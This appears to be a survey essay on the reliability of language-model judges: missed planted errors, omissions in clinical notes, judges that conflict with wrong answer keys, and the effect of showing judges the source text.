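Language-model judges should detect a changed name or number more easily, since they can compare two texts in detail. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues tested this in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), using a benchmark called FBI. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then introduce specific faults into the answers, such as "London" for "Poland" or 1887 for 1987. People checked every altered answer. The final set had 1,884 answers with faults and 516 with harmless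 changes.

The table shows the share of faults that GPT-4 Turbo missed as a judge. In the middle column, it had to choose between the original and the altered answer, with detailed rules but without being told which was the original.

| Type of task | Scoring one answer, no reference | Choosing between two answers, no reference | Scoring one answer, original as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 57% | 64% | 26% |
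| Factual questions | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Following instructions | 57% | 61% | 49% |
| Reasoning | 25% | 32% | 4% |

The columns with and without a reference measure different things, so the reference's large apparent benefit may be misleading. Without a reference, a fault counted as undetected if the score stayed the same or the judge didn't choose the original. With a reference, it counted as undetected only if the altered answer received a perfect score. A judge that rarely gives perfect scores does well on this second measure without finding any faults. Llama 3 70B missed only 1 to 5% of faults with a reference, but it gave perfect scores to just 13% of the answers with harmless changes, compared with 63% for GPT-4 Turbo.

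The middle and right-hand columns are still worth comparing, because the judge received the same two answers in both. On factual questions, it often failed to prefer the original answer when nothing identified it as correct. When the prompt presented the original as the reference, the judge could look for differences from it without knowing the facts. The task was also easier than most real grading, because the altered answer was a near copy of the reference and the error was one of the few differences.

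Sometimes the judge mentioned a fault in its written explanation but did not reflect it in the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that reading the explanations as well as the scores improved detection only slightly, so most of the faults missing from the scores were also missing from the explanations.

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to FBI's on newer judges. Their tool, from Megagon Labs, makes controlled changes to a judge's instructions or to the material it grades, and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. Without a reference, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected between 41% and 69% of the changes that made an answer worse, depending on the dataset and on which model wrote the changes.

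On a set of school mathematics problems, both judges gave the right verdict on at least 96% of the unaltered answers but detected only 41 to 68% of the planted faults. Detection rates depended heavily on the kind of fault. In one run, the DeepSeek judge missed every violation of a required format but was much better at noticing unmet requirements. These figures don't show whether judges have improved since FBI, because the tasks and faults are different.

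### Errors that leave no text behind

A judge can find and check a swapped name, but a missing fact leaves no wrong word to check. Fox and colleagues measured this difference using clinical notes, in a study at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. Their judges received the full transcript of a consultation along with the note, so they had all the evidence they needed.

The clinicians' own notes had too many discrepancies to serve as an answer key, so the researchers made one from the transcripts. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, and the list then went through three more model checks. The researchers corrected the notes using these lists, then made copies with one planted error each. The main test had 495 pairs of clean and flawed notes from 112 consultations. The flawed note lacked a fact in 293 pairs and had an added or altered one in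 202.

Deleting a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. The final test therefore includes partial removals. The fact is entirely absent from 150 notes, a fragment remains in 86, and 57 lack the main statement but restate the fact elsewhere.

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one GPT model by combining three choices: whether to check only for unsupported claims or also for missing ones, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times. They measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below its clean counterpart, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

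The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even the best judge scored only 0.69 when the fact was entirely absent and 0.53 when the note restated it elsewhere.

In practice a judge must decide whether to flag a single note without a clean version to compare it with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, barely better than chance. Yes-or-no judges that also checked for missing facts flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. Asking about omissions made the judges flag more notes of both kinds without making them much better at detecting what was missing.

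Better instructions had limited effect. The instructions for Composo's production judge had included a line saying that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%. Fox and colleagues also had a program rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that scored best, but the improvements disappeared on consultations that the program hadn't used.

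They propose that the open question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. A judge can search the transcript for an invented allergy that appears in the note, but to catch an omitted allergy, it first has to think to look for one. People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

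The gap between detecting added facts and detecting missing ones also appeared with a model from the Gemini family, but one Gemini judge flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones. How well a judge detects omissions in a single note therefore depends on the model. The GPT judges also had no budget for reasoning before they answered. When the researchers gave one of them a large reasoning budget, its score for telling notes with omissions from their clean versions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs.

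### Checking one fact at a time

If the difficulty is identifying the missing fact, giving the judge a list of facts to check should help. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that extracts about 39 facts from the transcript before it sees the note. It then removes weak entries, grades the rest by importance, and checks whether the note contains each one. It flags the note if any fact it graded critical is missing.

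They also tested a single prompt, produced by the automatic rewriting, that instructs a model to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. It had performed poorly without a reasoning budget, but with one it was the best detector of omissions in the study.

| Method | Added or altered facts, compared with clean twin | Omissions, compared with clean twin | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
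|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would flag about 74 of the 300 and miss the other 226, and it would also flag 19 clean notes. The single prompt would flag 111 of the notes with omissions and 43 clean ones. It costs $0.046 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

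The pipeline's advantage comes partly from how it uses its verdicts on individual facts. One missing fact among 38 lowers the share of facts present by only 2.6 percentage points, and even clean notes averaged 95.3% because they left out some minor facts. On a subset of 151 pairs, a threshold on this share caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false alarms.

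When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. The pipeline reached 0.79 on the same pairs by giving a separate verdict on every fact. However, it can miss invented claims, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still include a false statement. A system that uses the pipeline therefore needs a second judge to check for unsupported claims.

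The pipeline may have done well simply because it lists facts from a transcript in much the same way as the researchers built the test. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder fact-listing method, with its own prompts and a different model for extracting the facts, separated the pairs about as well. One author, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. A clinician from outside the team would have been a stronger check.

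Both methods did poorly when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who looked only at the examination findings could miss the remaining statement, because it was nearly always under a different heading. Some readers would still say these notes should not be flagged, since the information is there.

The rates also changed sharply on 261 real notes from three commercial products. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those that a review panel had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes leave out many things at once, and the panel may have missed omissions in some of the notes it cleared. After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The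 pipeline had no such adjustment. It named the same missing fact as the panel in 34 of the 45 notes with omissions that it flagged, according to a rough word-matching check.

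## When a language-model judge disagrees with its reference

A judge working from a reference note has no memory of the patient, but a judge of factual questions has often learned the answer in training. For example, a language model probably learned that Gianluigi Buffon won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, which is correct. If the answer key mistakenly lists Jens Lehmann, the judge has two conflicting secondhand accounts of the truth, one from its training and one from the key. When a candidate answers Buffon, the judge must either reject a correct answer or go against the key.

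### Four combinations

Call the answer a judge would give without seeing the reference its belief. The reference and the belief can each be right or wrong.

| | Belief right | Belief wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | Either one gives the correct verdict | Following the reference is correct; following the belief rejects correct answers |
| **Reference wrong** | Following the belief is correct; following the reference rejects correct answers | Either one rejects correct answers |

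In the last cell, the judge and the reference may also share a mistake, in which case they agree and a candidate with that mistake passes.

Whether a judge should trust its reference key or its own belief depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the key is wrong 50 times, the judge's belief is wrong 100 times, and both are wrong on 5. Only the key is right on 95 questions and only the belief is right on 45, so a judge that always overrode the key would use a wrong answer on 50 more questions than one that always followed it. In general, if the key is wrong with probability k and the belief with probability b, always overriding changes the share of questions judged against a correct answer by k − b, so it helps only if the belief is wrong less often than the key.

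When a weak judge disagrees with the answer key on simple trivia, the key should be right far more often than the judge. A strong model might do better than the key on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers found faults in at least 43% of the questions. A judge that overrides the key only when it is confident could do better than one that always follows the key or one that always trusts its own answer, but only if its confidence is reliable.

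### Swapping the answer key

Lee and colleagues tested which account judges follow by deliberately giving them wrong references. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, a set of science questions) and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change over time. For each question they made a second, wrong reference. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as "Joyce John II" in place of "Buffon". In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "Lehmann". A model then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, which gave four pairings of reference and candidate.

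| | Candidate: Buffon | Candidate: Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Key: Buffon** | Accept | Reject |
| **Key: Lehmann** | Reject | Accept |

These verdicts are right if the key is the only standard, as Lee and colleagues assume. A judge's accuracy with swapped keys is its average over the bottom row.

All thirteen language-model judges graded at least 92% of the SciQ pairings correctly in the random-swap test when they had the original keys. The table shows how seven of them did when the keys were swapped at random. The last two columns split the swapped result into its two pairings.

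| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Accepted the answer that matched the swapped key | Rejected the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
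| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

(The published figures for the larger reasoning model don't quite average out.)

A judge that went entirely by its own belief would score zero in both of the last columns. GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched the false key and most that were true, as if an answer had to agree with both the key and GPT-4o's memory. The small Qwen reasoning model came close to accepting any answer that agreed with either. Both rules give an accuracy of about 50%, but under a wrong key, GPT-4o would fail nearly everyone, while the small Qwen model would pass both the people who knew the answer and those whose wrong answer matched the key.

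Random swaps are also an extreme test. One produced a key in which the United States has 126 University of California schools, and another made Bing Russell Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Real keys are seldom wrong in this way. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points on SciQ and by 8 to 13 points on the other datasets. Llama-3.3-70B's fell by 13 points on SciQ and by less than 4 elsewhere. Lee and colleagues reply that a judge should follow its instructions however odd the key looks. Random swaps are a fair test of that, but the 49-point drop is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a judge would lose from ordinary errors in a key.

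### Is memory really the cause?

To check whether the judges' own knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues took the questions that a judge had answered differently from the original key and made the judge's answer the new key. On NQ-Open, the gap between original and swapped keys almost vanished. They conclude that judges can follow a swapped key when it doesn't contradict what they know.

I would expect a slightly different result if the explanation were complete.

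The original keys contradicted the judges' answers on these questions, so judges that relied on memory over the key should have done worse with the original keys than with the new ones. The judges did about equally well with both. Perhaps models are less confident on questions where their answers differ from the key. Some of the conflicts were also slight, such as "secularism" for "separationism".

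Two other results fit the idea that the strength of the model's belief matters. The gap was larger when the false key named a famous person (Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*) than when it named an obscure person. On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly, where a model has less basis for a strong belief, and larger for facts that never change.

### Better prompts and better models

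Lee and colleagues tried four ways to make GPT-4o follow the key. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell between the original and swapped keys.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Shown examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
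| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Simply telling the model to ignore outside knowledge helped somewhat, but most of the problem remained. Reasoning made the problem worse on SciQ's absurd keys. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one under random swaps, and in all 50 the model had relied on its own knowledge. But reasoning reduced the drop for plausible swaps on all four datasets, and by more than three quarters on PopQA and FreshQA. So the conclusion that prompting helps little holds best for the keys that are least like real ones.

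The claim that more capable judges are just as vulnerable is weaker still. It rests on comparisons within model families, where size alone clearly didn't help. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, did worse than Qwen-2.5-7B. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. On SciQ's random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version of the same size lost 49.3. The larger of the two reasoning models was also much steadier. Something in newer models or in training for reasoning seems to help a great deal. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so today's judges may do even better.

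GPT-5's few remaining errors on SciQ were mostly the opposite of GPT-4o's. With the false key, it accepted the original answer 8.2% of the time and rejected the matching answer only 1.2% of the time. Some of the 8.2% is ordinary leniency, since GPT-5 also accepted 4.8% of mismatched answers when the key was right.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic in *Task Matters*. They gave six models passages that contradicted what the models had learned and told them to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 points, when the passage was implausible. They suspect that stronger models may therefore be more biased judges. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and answering from a strange passage is harder than checking whether two short answers match, so the direct evidence from GPT-5 should count for more for grading.

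Judges may fairly rarely contradict their references when those are ordinary answer keys. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, in which the judge had ignored its reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference concerned the cast of the 2003 film, but the candidate sensibly read the question as being about the characters and replied that the two have no names. Thirty verdicts are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

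### What a correct reference is worth

Krumdick and colleagues measured whether a judge agrees with experts about what is correct, which is closer to what most users want than the obedience Lee and colleagues measured. They used 160 finance questions, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose faulty references they first repaired. Six models answered every question, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. They dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

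The measure of agreement is Cohen's κ, which corrects for the matches that two graders would produce by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ the share expected by chance. Suppose experts accept 60% of responses and the judge accepts 70%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still match on 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A judge that matched the experts on 77% would have a κ of (0.77 − 0.54) ÷ 0.46 = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

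In one test, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. The table gives GPT-4o's κ, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself.

| GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Reference written by GPT-4o | Reference written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Writing its own reference helped GPT-4o a little on questions it could answer correctly. On questions it couldn't, the reference was wrong, and its agreement with the experts (κ) fell to 0.16. The other four judges also gained nothing from self-written references on questions they couldn't answer. A human reference raised GPT-4o's κ on such questions to 0.83, because comparing a response with a correct solution is easier than finding the solution. For the same reason, when grading single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts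 better with human references (0.63) than GPT-4o did without any (0.47).

Krumdick and colleagues also compared kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, across all five judges.

| Reference | κ |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person, then altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

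Whether a reference was correct mattered much more than whether a human wrote it. A subtly wrong reference was worse than giving the judge no reference, but an irrelevant one did no harm overall, probably because a judge can recognize that it is irrelevant.

The κ of 0.21 also shows that the judges didn't always follow the altered references. A judge that did would have rejected nearly every response, which would have put its κ close to zero. In most of the exceptions, the judge wrongly claimed that the reference and the response agreed. But GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference openly. In one case, it pointed out that the altered reference had mixed up annuities and individual retirement accounts, and it accepted the correct response even though the prompt stated that the reference "is always correct".

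In a small test of 50 answers, Sun and colleagues found a less welcome way for a judge to disagree with its reference. Two people agreed with each other at a κ of 0.90, but GPT-4o agreed with them at only 0.79. One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the key was "Yes". The candidate had taken its answer from a deliberately absurd passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. This was an error when judged against the key, though few people would want a judge to accept such advice.

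### Judges that write their own reference

Without a reference, judges tend to be generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on the subset that people checked, the changes generally agreed with human graders. The 85% is the top of the range, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern with numerical ratings, which bunched near the top of the scale.

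A simple remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this with 11 judges and 21 tasks in *Do Before You Judge*. Without the remedy, the share of answers each judge accepted exceeded the share that was correct by 11 to 22 percentage points.

They also found that judges did far better on questions they could answer. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 91% on those questions and 35% on the rest. Lin and colleagues point out that much of this gap comes from how F1 is calculated. F1 here measures how well the judge picks out correct answers, and it falls when few answers are correct. That is usually the case on questions the judge can't answer, because the weaker models it is grading usually can't answer them either. A judge that accepts 90% of correct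 answers and 20% of wrong ones has an F1 of 94% if 90 of 100 answers are correct, but 49% if only 10 are, although it is no worse at judging. Krumdick and colleagues' pairs avoid this problem because each has exactly one correct response.

After controlling for whether the graded answer was correct, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly. Using the judge's own answer as the reference raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. This makes it easier to choose a judge, since a model that answers the questions well should also grade them well. But it doesn't add to what the judge knows, so the judge's mistakes move to the questions it can't answer, where GPT-4o's κ fell to 0.16. A developer who uses this method needs to know how many such questions there are, which requires a trustworthy answer key.

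### Obey or override

The main argument for following the reference is that it makes scores reproducible. If every judge follows it, two laboratories with different judges should get nearly the same result, and anyone who finds a mistake in the reference can correct it and recompute the scores. If judges override the reference, a score can change because someone upgraded the judge. Such a judge may also favour systems that share its beliefs. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than those of other models, and that the difference was largest when they had no reference or had written it themselves.

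A reference answer can also be more recent than the judge's training data. If a country has since changed its prime minister, a judge that relies on that data instead of the reference will reject the correct answer, probably with confidence.

The case for letting a judge override its reference is that many correct answers don't match the reference. Feng and colleagues had people fact-check the answers in a dataset whose original labels recorded only agreement with the references. About 30% of the answers labelled wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled right were factually incorrect. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

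The grader relies on the model's own knowledge when the note of retrieved facts doesn't settle a mismatch. An answer the model then considers correct earns only 0.75 of a mark before small adjustments. When the researchers removed the note, so the model judged mismatches from memory, the average of the two error rates rose from 7.7% to 8.7%, still below the 11.2% of the best judge that saw only the references.

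Feng and colleagues' grader was, however, less reproducible than two judges that used only the references, as advocates of following the reference would predict. When they replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with GPT-6.1 Terra, the grader's scores changed by an average of 0.033, compared with about 0.02 for the other two. With Terra, the grader's average error was no lower than theirs. When the answer key was complete, the simple yes-or-no judge was also more accurate than the grader. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* likewise concludes that a reference helps when only the answer it gives is acceptable. In a question-answering test, the reference raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919.

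Sun and colleagues warn that a model that accepts whatever is in its prompt is easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the text. This is a further risk of forcing a judge to accept its prompt, because part of that text comes from the system being tested.

Many grading prompts leave unclear whether the judge should follow the reference or its own knowledge. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* is clear because it rules out external knowledge. The prompt for a backup mathematics judge in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) asks whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". If the reference is wrong, no answer can be both, so a judge that took the prompt literally would reject every answer, as GPT-4o nearly did on SciQ. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge treats the model solution as the reference but gives comparable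 marks to a different solution that fits the facts of the case and has a sound legal argument.

### Reporting the conflict

A judge doesn't have to settle the conflict alone. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to mark every response as if the reference were correct, and to write down any error they found in the reference. A language-model judge can do the same with three steps:

1. Before it sees the key, the judge answers the question and records how sure it is.
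2. It then grades the candidate strictly against the key. This verdict counts towards the official score.
3. It separately records whether it thinks the candidate is correct, with its reason, and a program flags every case where the two verdicts differ.

Suppose the answer key accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, and the judge objects to 40 of the 300 rejections and 10 of the 700 acceptances. The report gives an official score of 70% and a possible range of 69% to 74%, depending on which objections are valid. A person then checks the 50 disputed cases instead of all 1,000. If 30 of the 40 rejected answers turn out to be correct and 4 of the 10 accepted ones wrong, the corrected score is 72.6%. The developers publish it with a new version of the key so that others can regrade older systems the same way.

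The range covers only the conflicts the judge flagged. If the judge and the key both have Lehmann, the judge flags nothing, so the person should also check a random sample of the cases where the two verdicts agree. Using a judge from a different model family than any model that wrote the key also helps.

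## What changes when the judge also sees the source

A judge that can read the Spanish note doesn't have to decide whether to trust the translator, because the note contains either "marzo" or "mayo". The source could settle many conflicts between a judge and its reference this way. But judges that receive the source differ greatly in how much they use it, and adding a reference sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

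### Human raters who see only a reference

Translation researchers have often asked people to compare a translation with a reference instead of the source, because readers of one language are easier to find than bilinguals. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference changes the ratings. They used machine translations of 100 Chinese news sentences that four teams of professionals had each translated into English. Four groups of five native English speakers rated all 100 machine translations from 1 to 5 according to how much of the reference's meaning they expressed. Each group had a different team's references. Five more raters, who could read Chinese, rated the same translations against the source.

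The four groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. One machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you", which is clumsy but close to the Chinese. It averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Raters also agreed slightly more when they had the same reference (κ = 0.197) than when they had different ones (κ = 0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias human raters.

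Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They found that the original code made the confidence intervals around the two κ values too narrow, because each interval covered too small a share of the resampled values. The code also drew only 50 random samples, where 1,000 is typical. After they corrected these and other errors, the intervals overlapped. They also pointed out that the average ratings of individual raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97, more than the 0.76 difference between the groups.

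The correction to the κ values is sound, but comparing groups with individuals is misleading because an average over five people varies much less than one person's ratings. Within the four groups, the gap between the most and least generous rater was 0.77 on average. If the reference had made no difference, the averages of four such groups would typically span only about 0.3. So the reference probably did affect the ratings.

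The raters had to judge how much of the reference's meaning a translation expressed, and "you cannot choose yourself" doesn't mean quite the same as "beyond the control of you". A low rating may have been correct by that standard even if the translation deserved a better one, so it doesn't make the raters biased.

Ma and colleagues then ran a test to separate differences in wording from real errors. Professional translators, who saw the source and the machine translation but no reference, corrected the same 100 translations and 70 English–Spanish ones. A corrected version keeps the machine's wording wherever it is right, so any difference between the two should be an error. Crowd workers rated every machine translation on a 100-point scale, in one run against the corrected version and in another against an ordinary reference. Each score was the average of at least 15 ratings.

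Translations that scored well against the corrected version hardly ever scored badly against the reference. Good translations with unusual wording would have done so if raters had favoured familiar wording. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish, while BLEU correlated with the ratings against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588.

Each language pair had one clear exception. In the Chinese–English case, the reference was wrong. In the English–Spanish case, the system translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a plain man), while the reference used "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both are acceptable translations, but they don't mean the same thing. A bilingual rater who saw the source could have avoided both mistakes.

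The two results are compatible. A correlation stays the same if a reference lowers every score by the same amount, so Ma and colleagues' test couldn't detect the shift between groups that Fomicheva and Specia found. Their test does show that the reference rarely changes which translations people consider better, provided researchers average enough ratings. Fomicheva and Specia's result is a warning about absolute scores from small panels. The shift may also be smaller on ordinary text, because Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences where the machine translation resembled some references much more than others.

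Both studies used systems that were weak by current standards. When translations differ widely in quality, a small shift in scores caused by the reference changes few rankings. It could change more rankings among today's closely matched systems.

### Showing language models the source

In experiments published in October 2026, Kumar and colleagues gave the same language-model judges the same prompts with and without the source. In one case, a user asked what a second-storey addition usually costs. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to give a figure. The judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three attempts without the passages, but when given them, it pointed out that one included a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

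The main test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 fact-checking datasets. Three judges had to decide whether a document supported each claim. Without the document, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795. Seeing the document also reduced the share of supported claims wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%.

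A harder test, on the RAGTruth dataset, required the judges to quote the faulty text in answers based on retrieved passages. The table gives F1 scores for how well the quoted characters matched the errors that human annotators marked.

| Judge | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

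Without the source, Opus did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash did with it, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much. The floor on a judge's error rate would lead us to expect this.

Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that what a judge sees matters more than the choice of judge is too strong for judges that have the source. On RAGTruth, giving Gemini the source passages raised F1 by 0.143, and then replacing Gemini with Opus raised it by another 0.140. Without the passages, using the better judge made little difference.

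The source also helped much less on some tasks. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and both gains were small enough to be noise. On translations from English into German and Russian, Gemini's share of marked errors found fell by 7 and 11 percentage points when it saw the source. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the source shifted the judge's attention to whether the translation kept the meaning, which is harder to check in a language the judge handles less well.

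### A correct reference can undo the benefit

The most surprising result came from FRANK, a dataset of news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 632 sentences under four conditions.

| Given with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
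| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

(The 95% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither text. The article alone helped a great deal, but only because the judge flagged fewer correct sentences. It also found slightly fewer errors. Adding the reference to the article undid most of this improvement. The judge flagged about 28 more of the 320 wrong sentences and about 122 more of the 312 correct ones.

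In the warehouse fire example, a judge that has both the article and a reference summary that omits the sixty firefighters may treat a mention of them as unsupported, even though the article confirms it. Kumar and colleagues propose that models rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one. They didn't test this explanation, but the judge's false alarm rate with both texts was much closer to its rate with the reference alone than to its rate with the article alone.

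Two repeat runs gave nearly the same balanced accuracy for the combination (0.619 and 0.627), so random variation in the judge's answers doesn't explain the drop. But the experiment covers only one dataset and one fairly old judge. A complaint counted if the judge raised it in any of three attempts, which inflates false alarms in every row. A judge explicitly told to use the article for facts and to treat the reference as one of many acceptable summaries might do better.

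On questions with a single correct answer, the same judge did better with a reference. Kumar and colleagues used 500 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct answer, an invented one and a supporting passage. With only the question, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645. It rose to 0.852 with the passage alone, 0.919 with the reference alone, and about 0.90 with both.

Part of that advantage is automatic, because the correct answers under test repeated the reference answers. The judge wrongly flagged only 4% of them. Real systems word their answers differently from the reference, so the judge would have more chances to reject correct ones. The share of invented answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage.

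### How far to trust these experiments

The study's three authors all work for a company called Hosho. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 specific predictions, most with a numerical pass mark. They tested 81, of which 32 met the mark and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they wrote them.

Of the 81 predictions, 32 (40%) passed. Most of the failures came from attempts to predict the size of an effect from a theory of control systems. The two simpler predictions about FRANK both passed: the reference was a worse guide than the article, and adding it to the article didn't help. The theory therefore has little support, but the measured differences don't depend on it.

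The scoring is a more serious weakness. In several tests, the judge described errors in its own words, and a small language model decided whether each description matched an error that annotators had marked. The FRANK and translation results depend on this matching model, but the LLM-AggreFact results, the HaluEval results and the F1 scores in the RAGTruth table don't.

The choice of matching method can reverse a result. In a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 65% of them without the source and 91% with it, according to the matching model. Under a simpler rule, which counts an error as found whenever the judge quotes the faulty text, the figures were 95% and 92%. The simpler rule can overcount when a judge quotes nearly everything, because a quote counts even if the judge's complaint is about something else. The matching model is therefore probably closer to the truth,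 although no person checked its decisions.

The FRANK pattern is more secure because it also appeared under the simpler rule. The judge did slightly worse with the reference alone (0.562) than with neither the reference nor the article (0.574), and in an earlier run under the same rule it did far better with the article (0.79).

### How much of the source a judge needs

Judging costs more when the source is longer, so Kumar and colleagues tested how much of the source they could remove, using 166 answers from RAGTruth. They kept the three source sentences nearest to each claim in an answer, which left 11% of the source on average. They again used the matching model to determine which errors the judge had found.

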